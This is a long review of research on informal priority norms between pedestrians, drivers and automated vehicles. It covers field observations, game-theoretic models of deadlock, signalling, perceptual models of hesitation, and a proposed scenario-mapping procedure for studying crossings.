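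The encounters between drivers offer some support for the idea that visible commitment helps a driver go first. In each encounter, the observers picked out one driver first. When only that driver signalled, he or she took priority in 11 of 25 encounters, compared with 12 of 84 when neither driver signalled. The pattern was weaker when only the other driver signalled. Most of the signals were turn indicators, which let others see a manoeuvre coming and wait for it to finish. But drivers may also be more likely to indicate when they can see that the way is clear, in which case the signal would not be the reason they went first.

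American research on pedestrians is stronger evidence that visible commitment itself has an effect. Uttley and colleagues cite observations by Crowley-Koch and colleagues (2011) at ten crosswalks without traffic lights, where pedestrians went first in 12% of encounters on average. The figure rose to up to 45% when they extended an arm or raised a hand towards the driver. Speed and layout are unlikely to explain such a difference. The gesture may have reminded drivers of an expectation they already accepted, or merely made the pedestrian easier to notice. Interviewing drivers just after they had passed could help separate these explanations, because a driver who had seen the pedestrian and felt guilty about driving on was probably aware of a norm.

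In Sydney, it was mostly pedestrians who made way. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2022) reviewed video from a small electric vehicle that a human drove around a university campus roughly once a week for 14 months. The vehicle made 52 trips and spent about 5.6 hours in two shared pedestrian areas and a car park. The driver kept to about 7.6 km/h, steered or changed speed to keep a suitable distance, and stopped only if someone was in the way. Pedestrians changed course in 108 of the 304 interactions, people standing nearby moved aside in another 40, and people stopped to let the vehicle pass in 22.

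These numbers don't measure how often pedestrians went first, because Wang and colleagues counted an interaction only when a pedestrian reacted to the vehicle, which leaves out anyone who walked on without reacting. The driving style also matters, because people have good reason to move when a vehicle keeps coming until somebody blocks it, whatever they think of its right to be there.

A few people did more than get out of the way. Three pedestrians apologised. A man playing a ball game stopped the other players, had them clear a path and waved the vehicle through. On another trip, a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking a narrow entrance without realising it. The vehicle waited for two and a half minutes, until a woman passing by asked them to move, then smiled and nodded at the driver. She had nothing to gain, so her intervention is better evidence of a norm than all 108 changes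 of course. The norm she enforced was closer to an expectation that people should not hold up a vehicle once they know it is waiting than to a general rule that vehicles go first.

In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the United States and Canada directly about such expectations, using sketches of nine encounters with a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. The cart's top speed was 9.5 mph (15 km/h). About half the participants imagined themselves as pedestrians and the rest as passengers.

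One sketch showed the cart stuck behind a pedestrian who had other people on one side and pylons on the other. Most participants in the pedestrian's role chose to get out of its way, while most in the passenger's role thought the cart should stay behind until it had room to overtake. Eleven passengers said the cart should not rely on people moving. Pedestrians often explained their choice by saying that they disliked being followed or might be hit, and only two mentioned the cart's right of way. These reasons suggest that many pedestrians would move out of fear, which a researcher filming this scene in a real mall might mistake for an informal rule that carts have priority.

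Golchoubian and colleagues drew some tentative norms from the full set of answers for how a cart should move among pedestrians. It should pass oncoming groups on the right, overtake on the left, and keep its path as separate from theirs as possible. It should change speed rather than swerve to avoid a collision, signal its next move with lights or sounds, and stop completely for a child who is running about. Participants rated a cart that signalled a crowd to let it through as less safe than one that followed at the crowd's pace.

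Many of these preferences came from the rules of the road. Participants' most common reason for choosing which side of a corridor the cart should use, given 37 times, was that faster traffic keeps left or overtakes on the left. People seem to apply traffic law even where it has no force, perhaps because it is the one set of rules they can expect strangers to know. The sketches could not convey speed or the feeling of a cart close behind, so the answers are better evidence of what people think is proper than of what they would do.

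### Following people who have begun to cross

Drivers give way more readily to groups than to people on their own. In the Leeds car park, no driver went ahead of any of the 18 groups, but drivers went ahead of 13 of the 48 lone pedestrians. Uttley and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same finding, one of them the Czech research by Sucha and colleagues. Drivers may feel it is rude to make several people wait for one, or they may find it easier to slip past one person than past a line of five.

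The Sydney results count against the idea that groups have priority just because they are groups. Groups were more likely than lone pedestrians to move aside for the vehicle. They did so in 27 cases, compared with about 15 expected if group size made no difference. Lone pedestrians were more likely to stop and let the vehicle go first. Warnings within groups may explain part of this difference, since in 25 interactions someone alerted companions who had not noticed the vehicle.

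A group also changes what an individual pedestrian does. In *Pedestrian Groups Matter*, Hübner, Baude and Bengler (2024) put 42 people in a virtual street with an automated vehicle and found that a simulated group at the roadside significantly affected how they behaved and saw the situation. In *Crossing the line* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment with 44 people, Hübner and colleagues varied what the group did. The vehicle had an external display (lights, text, symbols or sounds that address people outside it). Participants crossed earlier and more confidently when the group set off. This saved time when the vehicle was stopping, but participants also followed the group early when the vehicle was about to pass. Almost three-quarters said afterwards that the group had influenced them.

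*The Additional Pedestrian's Behavior* tested this with a real vehicle in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a human drives a vehicle that appears to drive itself. An external display showed that either pedestrians or the vehicle had priority. Participants were either alone or with a second pedestrian who followed or ignored the display. The second pedestrian's presence and behaviour significantly affected when the 35 participants started to cross and what they decided to do.

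A rule of priority does not easily explain why participants stepped out in front of a vehicle that was about to pass, because nobody had given the group priority. They probably took the group's movement as a sign that it was safe to go. A norm would be easier to detect when a driver lets the first few people cross and then sets off before the stragglers. Objections from the stragglers or bystanders would show that people expect drivers to wait for the whole group, but if the stragglers stop at the kerb without objecting, following the group is more likely to be a habit of copying others.

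### Courtesy, or fear of causing harm

Drivers sometimes yield when they have legal priority. *Yielding behavior and traffic conflicts at cyclist crossing facilities* (2018) reports that drivers did this for cyclists at crossings on right-turn lanes. The data could not show why, but the drivers may have been courteous or afraid of injuring someone.

Fear of causing an injury and courtesy would both lead a driver to slow down, but they predict different behaviour in other encounters. A driver who fears causing an injury should give way less readily to a van than to a cyclist, and should have no reason to give way once the cyclist has clearly stopped. A courteous driver might still wave a stationary cyclist across. Mohammadi, Kalantari and colleagues found that professional drivers were less likely than other drivers to give way to cyclists. Professionals may be in more of a hurry, or better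 at judging when a cyclist is going to stop. If a norm required drivers to give way in those encounters, professional drivers either did not share it or felt able to ignore it.

Courtesy also depends on other expectations, because letting someone go first is generous only if the person yielding could have gone first. Where pedestrians routinely thank drivers for stopping, they may believe the driver had priority and chose to give it up, even at a crossing where the law requires the driver to wait. Researchers studying informal priority could therefore record who thanks whom as well as who goes first.

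### How much depends on the place

Uttley and colleagues compare their results with studies from three other countries. Várhelyi (1998) observed a zebra crossing in Sweden, Ferenchak and Marshall (2018) recorded who gave way at busy junctions in India, and Crowley-Koch and colleagues provide a figure for the United States.

| Place | Setting | Encounters in which the pedestrian went first |
|---|---|---|
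| Sweden | Zebra crossing without lights, away from junctions, on a 50 km/h road | 5% |
| United States | Ten crosswalks without lights | 12%, or up to 45% with a hand signal |
| India | 37 junctions with many kinds of traffic | 54% |
| Leeds | Station car park | 65% |

The sites in the table differ too much to show which countries have more courteous drivers. A Swedish driver travelling at 50 km/h between junctions has more to lose by stopping than someone looking for a parking space in Leeds. Ferenchak and Marshall also found that drivers became more likely to give way as the number of pedestrians rose, particularly relative to the number of vehicles. Drivers' behaviour can vary as much within one city as it does across the table. In Munich, most drivers slowed for pedestrians at the zebra crossing and none did at the jaywalking site. To isolate national differences, researchers would have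 to compare crossings with the same layout, speed and volume of traffic.

Differences in how drivers signal are harder to explain by road layout. Färber (2016), whom Uttley and colleagues cite, writes that sounding the horn can express anger in some countries but is often a friendly greeting in China. In southern Europe, drivers may combine the horn with sharp acceleration as they merge into a gap. The road does not determine what a horn means, so these differences look like real conventions. An automated vehicle that learned the horn's meaning in one country could misread it in another.

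Another way to find out how much a pattern depends on the layout is to change the layout while the road users stay the same. Leschik and Gimm describe a trial at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, where streams of cyclists used to cross all at once. Planners painted rows of give-way triangles on a cycle path that had previously had priority. There were fewer conflicts afterwards, and cyclists were satisfied with the result, so the old pattern depended partly on the markings. But some cyclists needed time to get used to stopping there, because they still expected to have priority.

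## Hesitation and deadlock: why both sides sometimes wait

When two road users have different expectations about who goes first, they may collide or both wait. If a driver expects pedestrians to go first and the pedestrian expects cars to go first, both wait, which is called a deadlock. A deadlock can also arise between people with the same expectations if one hesitates and the other misunderstands why.

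### Three reasons to pause

A pedestrian who slows near the kerb may be gathering information, such as how fast a car is coming, or offering to let the driver go first. The pedestrian may also doubt that a driver who has slowed down is giving way. Drivers pause for the same reasons.

| Reason for the pause | What should end it | What the other party may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A better view of the other's speed, distance or course | An offer to wait |
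| Offering the first move | The other party goes | Indecision, or not having noticed them |
| Doubting an offer | A clearer offer, such as a full stop | A refusal |

Suppose a pedestrian slows down to judge an approaching car. The driver can't tell whether the pedestrian is about to step out, and slows down to find out. To the pedestrian, this looks like a weak offer to let them cross, because the car is still moving, so they wait to see whether it will stop. The driver sees them standing still even though the car has slowed, concludes that they don't want to cross, and speeds up a little. The pedestrian, who had just decided to go, pulls back. If the driver brakes again in response, the exchange starts over.

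At first, each side paused to see what the other would do, not to let the other go first. Each pause then gave the other side a new reason to wait. The drivers in the Leeds car park who slowed without stopping may have been in this position.

The way a pause ends gives some evidence of its cause. A person who only needs a better view will probably decide as the car gets closer, even if the driver does nothing new. Someone who has offered to let the other party go first will probably wait until the other party accepts or their own patience runs out. Someone who doubts such an offer needs the other party to make it clearer. But a driver has to respond to a pause before finding out what ends it.

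### The game of chicken, with numbers

Game theorists often model such standoffs as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. At a crossing, each road user chooses whether to go or wait. The losses below are invented, where 1 is the time a road user loses by letting the other pass. Each cell lists the pedestrian's loss first.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
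|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither party would want to change after learning the other's. This game has two obvious equilibria, one in which the pedestrian goes and the driver waits, and one in which they do the reverse. But two strangers in identical positions can't tell which equilibrium they are in. If they have to behave alike, the only equilibrium left is a mixed one, in which each goes with some probability p.

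To find p, consider the pedestrian's costs when the driver goes with probability p:

- Going costs 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p.
- Waiting costs 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

If one of these were lower, the pedestrian would always choose that option. The pedestrian is willing to leave the choice to chance only when the two are equal, so 100p = 2 − p, which gives p = 2/101, or about 2%. The same calculation applies to the driver.

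Each road user therefore waits with probability 99/101, so both wait in (99/101)², or about 96%, of encounters. Exactly one goes in about 3.9% of encounters, and they collide in about one in 2,550. Each loses 1.98 on average, almost twice the loss from reliably giving way to someone who reliably goes.

Deadlock is more likely when a collision would be more dangerous. If the penalty for a collision is C, each side goes with probability 2/(C + 1). When C is 10,000, both wait 99.96% of the time.

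These figures are for a standoff that ends after one round. Now each round of mutual waiting gives both parties a loss of 1 and leads to another identical round. The expected loss from going is still 100p, so in equilibrium that is also the expected loss from starting a new round. The expected loss from waiting is p + (1 − p)(1 + 100p). Setting the two equal gives 100p² = 1, so each party goes with probability 1/10. People go more often in this version because waiting may only prolong the standoff. A standoff lasts about five rounds on average, and one in 19 ends in a collision. Even if the loss from a collision were a million, about one in 2,000 would end that way. Ordinary streets are much safer than this, so people must settle most encounters by some other means.

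### How a convention or an early cue helps

A shared convention is one such means. If both parties know that pedestrians go first at a certain crossing, the pedestrian loses 0 and the driver loses 1. The pedestrian would lose 2 by waiting as well, and the driver would lose 100 by going, so both have reason to follow the convention. The opposite convention would be just as stable, which helps explain how informal priority can differ between places and still hold in each.

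A convention settles who goes first only if both parties follow the same one. Suppose the law gives pedestrians priority at a crossing where local people usually let cars through. An automated vehicle that follows the law will stop for a pedestrian who follows local practice, and both will wait. If the law instead gives cars priority but drivers there usually let pedestrians cross, both may go.

Where there is no convention, a small early cue can have the same effect. If a quicker step towards the kerb makes the driver think there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian will go, the driver's expected loss is 10 from going and 1.9 from waiting, so the driver should wait, even though the pedestrian will probably wait too.

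The pedestrian needs much more persuading. Going makes sense only if the chance that the driver will go is below 2/101, so the pedestrian has to be more than 98% sure that the driver will wait, which is why people so easily doubt an offer. A slight movement is enough to make a cautious driver hold back, but the pedestrian also has to know that the driver noticed it and has decided to wait. If only one of them notices a cue, both can end up waiting.

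### Sequential chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and people can change their minds in that time. To allow for this, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed a version of the game called sequential chicken in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* Two road users approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot steer, stop or signal, so each can judge the other only by position. Both lose time with every turn, but arriving together is far worse for them.

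The modeller solves the game backwards, starting beside the crossing point, where the values are given, and working outwards. If the players are y and x squares from the crossing point, their next position will be (y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) or (y − 2, x − 2). Once the modeller knows what each of these positions is worth to each player, the present turn is a game with four outcomes, like the table above.

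When two players start level, the chance that each will slow down on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. If only one slows, the tie is broken, and both then move fast because they know who goes first. If both slow, they are still level and have to negotiate again. The chance that one of them will have given way approaches certainty but never reaches it. Fox and colleagues therefore concluded that when position is the only signal, optimal play must include some chance of a collision.

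The model also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. Fox and colleagues discard the asymmetric ones where they can, average the remaining strategies, and let simulated players adjust to each other until they settle on one equilibrium. But a convention of priority produces an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one party reliably goes and the other reliably waits. Sequential chicken therefore models strangers who have no norm to guide them. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball had earlier proposed letting local social norms determine the equilibrium, which is closer to how streets work but requires the modeller to know those norms.

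*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and Markkula, 2018) fitted the model to people who played it as a board game. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) then studied ordinary walking. Nine pairs of university staff and students started six metres from a crossing point marked on a floor and tried to pass it as soon as possible. Sometimes both players gave way at once and had to try again. A laser scanner produced complete tracks for only 14 games. In the best fit, bumping into someone was about as bad as losing half a turn, and a turn lasted less than a tenth of a second. The players wanted to win and knew that a bump would not hurt.

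*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle that chose its speed by sequential chicken. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. Participants had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a contest in which the two would otherwise have arrived together. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. These percentages are weak evidence of how assertive people are, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to keep the contests close.

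As the model predicts, pedestrians became more likely to give way as they approached, starting from almost never at four metres. But in the last metre they gave way nearly every time, whereas the model predicts about half the time. Soni and Fox think that a vehicle so close may have made people freeze. The model fit best when a collision was treated as only as bad as losing three seconds. This figure may be so low because participants knew that the passenger could stop the vehicle. Three who forced emergency stops said they had been testing this. The figure may also reflect discomfort at having a vehicle in one's personal space more than fear of being hit.

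These experiments are a poor guide to deadlock because their penalty for a collision is so low, and deadlock depends on collisions being terrible. In the one-round game, if a collision were only three times as bad as letting the other pass, each party would go half the time and both would wait in only a quarter of encounters. Sequential chicken also leaves out complete stops so that every game ends, which means it can represent two people who keep slowing down for each other but not two who stand and wait.

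Even the game's prediction about who goes first depends on how it is modelled. Soni and Fox describe an extension in which a car has less to lose than a pedestrian, and therefore gives way less and goes first more often. In the mixed equilibrium of the one-round game, by contrast, each party goes with whatever probability leaves the other indifferent between going and waiting. Making a collision worse for the pedestrian alone therefore makes the driver go less often and leaves the pedestrian's behaviour unchanged, which few people would recognise as how traffic works.

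### A vehicle that always yields

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) used the game of chicken to predict what will happen when one player is sure to back down. He argued that pedestrians now give way to cars even where they have legal priority, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. He expected automated vehicles to be sober, attentive and law-abiding, so pedestrians could step out whenever the vehicle had room to brake. They would even gain by seeming unpredictable, since a cautious vehicle slows down for anyone who might walk into the road.

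In the table of costs, this is the case where the driver's probability of going is zero. The pedestrian's cost is 0 for going and 2 for waiting, so the pedestrian always goes, and the vehicle's cost is 1. For a single encounter this is a good outcome, with no deadlock and the lowest possible total cost. But when the vehicle gives way to every pedestrian in a steady stream, it has what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. This differs from deadlock because the pedestrians keep moving.

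The same policy can also cause deadlock if pedestrians don't trust it. With these values, a pedestrian who is only 90% sure that the vehicle will stop should wait, and the vehicle will wait too. Many participants in the dummy-steering-wheel study had this kind of doubt. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore holds only if people can recognise an automated vehicle and have learned that it always stops. Until then, automated vehicles could cause more standoffs than human drivers do.

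The argument also depends on people taking any advantage they safely can. The Sydney pedestrians who apologised to the campus vehicle did not behave like that, though that vehicle had a human driver. Millard-Ball's case was a thought experiment, and in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* he said he wanted to try stepping in front of an automated vehicle but always saw them "a bit too late".

The remedy implied by sequential chicken is for the vehicle to yield almost every time, but not always. In the one-round game, a pedestrian should wait if the vehicle's chance of going is above 2/(C + 1). For someone who rates a collision as a million times worse than a short delay, a chance of two in a million is enough. Even at that rate, a manufacturer would be programming a vehicle to hold its course towards a person. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close could replace the threat of a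 collision. The vehicle would have to do this more often, because the penalty is milder.

### When to believe a signal

The parties can also break the deadlock by telling each other what they are going to do. Game theorists call a signal "cheap talk" if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off, and the receiver then has to consider whether the sender would gain by lying.

In the film version of chicken, a driver loses face by swerving alone, but not if both drivers swerve. A driver who has secretly decided to swerve therefore wants the other to swerve too, and has a reason to pretend to be driving straight on. At a crossing, waiting while the other party also waits is worse than waiting while the other goes. A pedestrian who has decided to wait therefore wants the driver to go, which means a loss of 1 instead of 2, and gains nothing by pretending otherwise. This makes an offer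 to wait believable even when it is only a wave. The parties still disagree about who should go first, so both have a reason to announce early that they are going.

In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling tested whether selfish road users benefit from signals. They simulated 30,000 lane changes under each of several conditions. A driver in the main lane decides whether to allow or block a driver who wants to join, who in turn decides whether to join or wait. The joining driver doesn't know whether the other driver is attentive, or whether they would retaliate by tailgating. Signalling carries no penalty, and each driver cares only about their own comfort, safety and time.

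In this simulation, both drivers did better on average when the joining driver could read the other's acceleration, and better still with gestures and eye contact. But reading acceleration alone did not reduce the outcome closest to deadlock, in which the main-lane driver makes room and the joining driver waits anyway. When the drivers did not know each other's preferences, this happened 191 times without communication, 193 times when the joining driver could read acceleration, and 166 times with gestures and eye contact. When they did know each other's preferences, the figures were 162, 166 and 119.

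Bitar and colleagues built the honesty of the signals into their model. Attentive drivers gave a cooperative signal 80% of the time if they were cooperative and 20% of the time if they were punitive. The simulation shows that relying on mostly honest signals is beneficial, but it doesn't explain why drivers would keep signalling honestly.

A sequel, *To Signal or Not to Signal?* by Bitar and colleagues (2026), let the joining driver choose between indicating and forcing a way in without warning. When neither driver knew the other's preferences, having this choice cut joining drivers' average loss by about a third compared with always signalling, and crashes and near misses also became rarer. The share of refused offers hardly changed. The result depends heavily on the simulation's rules, which give whoever moves first an advantage because a main-lane driver can punish a forced entry but cannot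 block it.

A pedestrian's nearest equivalent is to step out without looking at the driver. The students in Smith's example who resolutely ignore the traffic are hard to bargain with, and their intention to go is believable, because they appear not to receive any signal that could change their minds. Stepping out like this is much more dangerous for a pedestrian than the equivalent is for either simulated driver, since the model gave both drivers the same penalty for a crash. Neither simulation included pedestrians, and neither set of results was fitted to human behaviour.

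A signal can also be believable because sending it puts the sender at a disadvantage. Zgonnikov describes a simulation by Sadigh and colleagues (2018) in which an automated vehicle learned to back down at a junction to show that it was yielding. A vehicle that backs down loses time if it then tries to go first, so it has little reason to bluff. A pedestrian's step forward is easier to reverse. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control a simulated car, includes a pedestrian who either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. The benchmark treats this as a signalling game, in which the car has to infer a hidden intention from an action. On a real street, a pedestrian may lurch in the same way because they meant to cross and then had doubts.

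### Hesitation from imperfect vision

Game theory explains hesitation by what each party expects of the other, while another line of research explains it by what the pedestrian can see, even when the car does not respond to them. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, built a simulated pedestrian that makes the best decisions it can with imperfect eyesight. It judges a car's distance from the car's angle below the horizon, so a small error in that angle causes a much larger error in distance when the car is far away than when it is near. It combines successive glimpses to estimate the car's position and speed.

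A computer then found a good strategy by trial and error. The simulated pedestrian earned 20 points for crossing and lost 20 for a collision, with a small deduction for time. It also lost points if it crossed while the car's image was growing quickly, because people tend to avoid things that loom towards them.

The researchers compared this pedestrian with 20 people from an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Giles and colleagues (2019). Each person stood at a zebra crossing, looked towards an approaching car and pressed a button when it felt safe to cross. In six scenarios the car kept its speed, and in eight it braked from the start and stopped four or eight metres away.

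With perfect vision and no dislike of looming, the simulated pedestrian set off at once whenever there was time to cross. Its average crossing times differed from the human ones by 2.9 seconds. The error fell to 1.3 seconds with imperfect vision alone, 0.94 with a dislike of looming alone and 0.34 with both. Some of the 2.9-second error came from people waiting for a car to pass when it was never going to stop. People also waited in front of cars that were already braking for them, and the model with both features reproduces this without any rule about courtesy or priority.

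This fits the idea that pedestrians pause to gather information, though not perfectly. If people pause because they can't see well, worse vision should mean longer pauses, but in the full model, more visual noise led to slightly earlier crossings. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian with very poor vision gains too little from waiting, but say they do not fully understand the effect. Human crossing times also varied more than the simulated ones.

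A more basic limit is that the car followed a script, so participants could not make it hesitate. They also could not change their minds after pressing the button. The experiment can show how one person's uncertainty delays a crossing, but not how that delay affects a driver.

### A simulated pedestrian that learns to hesitate

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026), the simulated pedestrian is no longer restricted to a single decision. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It crosses roads with several lanes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its vision is imperfect, it perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and its movements start about a third of a second after it chooses them. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision, with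 smaller penalties for delay, near misses, running and stepping back.

Nobody programmed the simulated pedestrian to hesitate or retreat at particular moments, but after training it often paused or stepped back before entering the road. The odds of hesitation rose nearly twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic. The pedestrian also abandoned crossings it had begun, more often in heavier traffic. When the researchers presented the same gap repeatedly, the pedestrian refused it at first but eventually took it, much as impatient people do. The cause may be different, however, because each training trial ended after 60 seconds, and a pedestrian still at the kerb by then lost the chance of a reward.

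Wang, Ebel and colleagues counted any stop of at least 0.3 seconds before entering the road as hesitation, so their count includes pedestrians who had already decided to let three cars pass. Heavy traffic forces everyone to wait for a gap, so some of the steep increase is probably ordinary waiting rather than indecision.

The vehicles in training never yielded to the pedestrian, although they sometimes slowed for signals or other traffic. The model's pauses therefore came from imperfect information and the balance between delay and danger, not from offers or doubts about an offer. The researchers then trained the model further in a setting where vehicles yielded much more, and it hesitated and retreated less. This suggests that a pedestrian can learn a local norm from experience without being told it. But traffic in the new setting was also slower and lighter, which may explain part of the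 change.

The model only roughly imitates people. The researchers chose its rewards by hand, and for most of its behaviour they checked only whether effects went in the same direction as in earlier studies. In 10,000 trials, it crossed successfully 82.3% of the time, failed to cross within a minute 10.2% of the time, and was hit 7.5% of the time. CARLA's standard pedestrian was hit in 23.3% of trials, but either collision rate would be catastrophic on a real street.

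The strategic and perceptual accounts differ most clearly once a car has stopped completely nearby. Its image no longer grows and its distance is easy to judge, so a pedestrian who was only waiting for a better view should soon set off. A pedestrian who doubts that the driver will stay put, or who is offering the driver the first move, may keep waiting. None of these models has shown how a pedestrian and driver who are both waiting get moving again. Sequential chicken has no complete stops, the car in the 2024 experiment ignored the pedestrian, and the pedestrian in the 2026 model learned mostly from traffic that would not yield. Researchers could start by timing pauses from the moment the car stops and asking both people what they were waiting for.

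## Scenario mapping, phase by phase

A pause at the kerb lasts a few seconds, and few people have ever had to explain one. Scenario mapping divides the encounter into phases so that participants can explain it a little at a time. They chart what each party felt and thought in each phase. A researcher can then look on the finished map for the moment when the two parties began to understand the encounter differently.

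### The Stanford workshop

Researchers tried the method on traffic at a workshop on 22 September 2024 in Stanford, California, during AutomotiveUI, a conference on how people interact with vehicles. In *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?*, Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues (2025) report that 15 attendees took part. The workshop was about "multi-agent" research, which follows several road users at once, whereas most experiments put one person in front of one vehicle. The attendees worked in three groups, on research in real streets, virtual reality and computer models, and only the first group mapped scenarios.

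That group watched videos of automated vehicles driving and looked for situations in which several road users could realistically affect one another. They divided a scenario into several phases and drew a continuous line to show how one road user felt throughout, on a vertical scale from −2 to +2. They also wrote down that person's thoughts. A line in another colour showed how a second road user felt on the same chart. Bazilinskyy and colleagues reproduce two scenarios that the group charted.

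The group concluded that pedestrians often decide to cross, or hesitate, because of a vehicle's subtle movements, and that drivers negotiate right of way informally at junctions. It took both as signs that people in traffic rely heavily on shared, often tacit understandings. The group thought multi-agent research could help identify and organize these norms, and could explore whether external displays might reinforce or even subtly change them. Members also wanted research on communication to go beyond hypothetical encounters and address real hesitation, anxiety and trust. One member had ridden in a robotaxi that struggled with an unexpected construction zone, which the group cited as a reminder of how unpredictable streets are.

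They also agreed that multi-agent studies on real streets are expensive, slow, hard to set up and potentially dangerous, and that traffic laws and attitudes differ between countries. A mapping exercise avoids most of these problems because it needs only a video, some paper and a few coloured pens.

The exercise was probably meant to start a discussion more than to test a method. In the workshop proposal, *It Is Not Always Just One Road User*, Bazilinskyy, Ebel and colleagues (2024) planned two group discussions, one on whether the field needs multi-agent research and one on how to advance it. The proposal lists flip charts and sticky notes but does not mention scenario mapping.

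The organisers also ran an online questionnaire, which 19 people completed. They recruited some respondents from the workshop's registration list and others through flyers, word of mouth and a social event at the conference, so the answers are not an independent check on the workshop. Seventeen respondents worked in academia. None regularly did multi-agent research and nearly half had never done any, although one remarked that "everything is almost always multi-user". When asked what they would need to start, eight mentioned technology and hardware, and four mentioned expertise in methods and a firmer theory.

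About 75% of respondents rated the complexity of such studies as a barrier or a major barrier, though it is somewhat unclear which question they were answering. The chart of this result in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' paper has a heading about barriers to "publishing data via open access", but its caption refers to barriers to multi-agent research. Answer options such as "complexity of studies" fit the caption better, so the heading may be left over from another survey.

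### Where the method comes from

Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite Tharon Howard's brief overview of journey mapping (2014) for the idea of mapping scenarios. In journey mapping, a service design technique, a company or public body charts a customer's experience of a service step by step. O'Reilly's *Customer Journey Maps*, a book chapter, finds the basic idea in the "moments of truth" of Jan Carlzon, an airline executive, but adds that Carlzon never spoke of a map. Journey mapping emerged shortly before 2000, as companies began to manage customer experience in its own right.

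A guide from the Government of Ontario describes a common layout, with the user's satisfaction on the vertical axis and the periods before, during and after the service on the horizontal axis. The Stanford group kept this layout in its charts and added a second person.

*Customer Journeys* (Følstad and Kvale, 2018) reviews 45 papers on the subject. One map it reprints, by Crosier and Handford (2012), charts how blind and partially sighted people felt about a shopping trip, from planning it at home to finding goods in the shop. Part of the map covers the streets on the way, where the shoppers worried about uneven paving, physical obstacles and other people's reactions.

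Følstad and Kvale distinguish between mapping a service "as is" and proposing one "to be". This matters for research on norms because a map of a real encounter can contain evidence of what people there expect, while a map of an imagined one contains only what its authors think people would expect. The Stanford maps fall in between, because the participants created the scenarios themselves after watching real videos.

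*Improving Onboarding with Employee Experience Journey Mapping* describes how staff at the Montana State University library mapped the experiences of two new employees. In the maps of the first day and first week, the top row showed the expected journey, based on the employee's agenda. The middle row showed what happened, with good experiences placed high and bad ones low, and the bottom row listed recommendations. The staff had expected one employee to complete her paperwork smoothly, but she had forgotten some of her documents and felt embarrassed. In response, the library wrote a checklist of what to tell new employees before they arrive.

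A crossing differs from these journeys in two ways that affect the method. A customer follows a path that an organisation has laid out, but nobody has designed the meeting between a pedestrian and a car, and the two have different goals, so one line on the map is not enough. A crossing is also much shorter. The Montana staff followed their newcomers for six months and collected more material than they could easily digest, whereas a crossing may last ten seconds, and participants will struggle to remember its parts without a video.

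Designers of automated vehicles still use journey maps, though mostly for the people inside. *Beyond Driving* (2026) asked participants to fill in a journey canvas that left out the middle part, the ride itself, so that they could act it out later. A map for a study of crossings would cover only that middle part.

### A procedure for crossings

Bazilinskyy and colleagues did not publish instructions, but their charts and the advice in journey-mapping guides suggest a procedure with five steps:

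1. Choose one encounter that took place, preferably one on video in which somebody paused, backed out or showed annoyance.
2. Divide it into phases at events that anyone can see, such as the car starting to brake or a foot leaving the kerb.
3. Have each party map the encounter alone. For each phase, they draw their line between −2 and +2, write down what they were thinking, and say what they expected the other to do next.
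4. Lay the lines over each other on the same time axis.
5. Find every point where the lines diverge or one of them changes direction. Ask each party what had just happened, what they had expected instead, and whether anyone had done something wrong.

The choice of encounter matters because smooth crossings give people little to talk about. It is also better to map one encounter well than to diagram everything that might have happened. The University of Glasgow's *User journey map*, a short guide to the technique, recommends mapping one type of user in one scenario, without branches.

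Guides differ on when to define the phases. Superbloom's *user journey mapping template* has people record everything first and group it into phases afterwards, which works well for a service with an obvious before and after. At a crossing, people who choose their own phases are likely to use boundaries such as "when the driver let me go". That boundary assumes an answer to the question under study, and the driver may disagree with it. A change in the car's speed is a neutral boundary that both parties can find on the video. Some boundaries could come from the three phases that Gorrini and colleagues observed in pedestrians' approach, but others have to come from the car's movements.

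Separate maps are important because the differences between people's accounts are the data. Australian National University's *Journey mapping*, a guide for students, advises against completing a first map as a group and suggests talking to people in different roles, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car owner. The Montana newcomers, who at first attended meetings together, asked after a month to be seen individually. In traffic, separate maps also keep one person's account from influencing another's. A pedestrian who has just heard the driver say "I was waiting for you" can no longer report, uninfluenced, that she thought the car was parking.

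For the third step, Superbloom's template includes useful questions about whether the situation met the person's expectations, why they made their decisions, and whether their actions were conscious. People don't reliably know whether they acted consciously, but an answer like "I just stepped back" shows the researcher where to look for a habit or norm that the person has never put into words.

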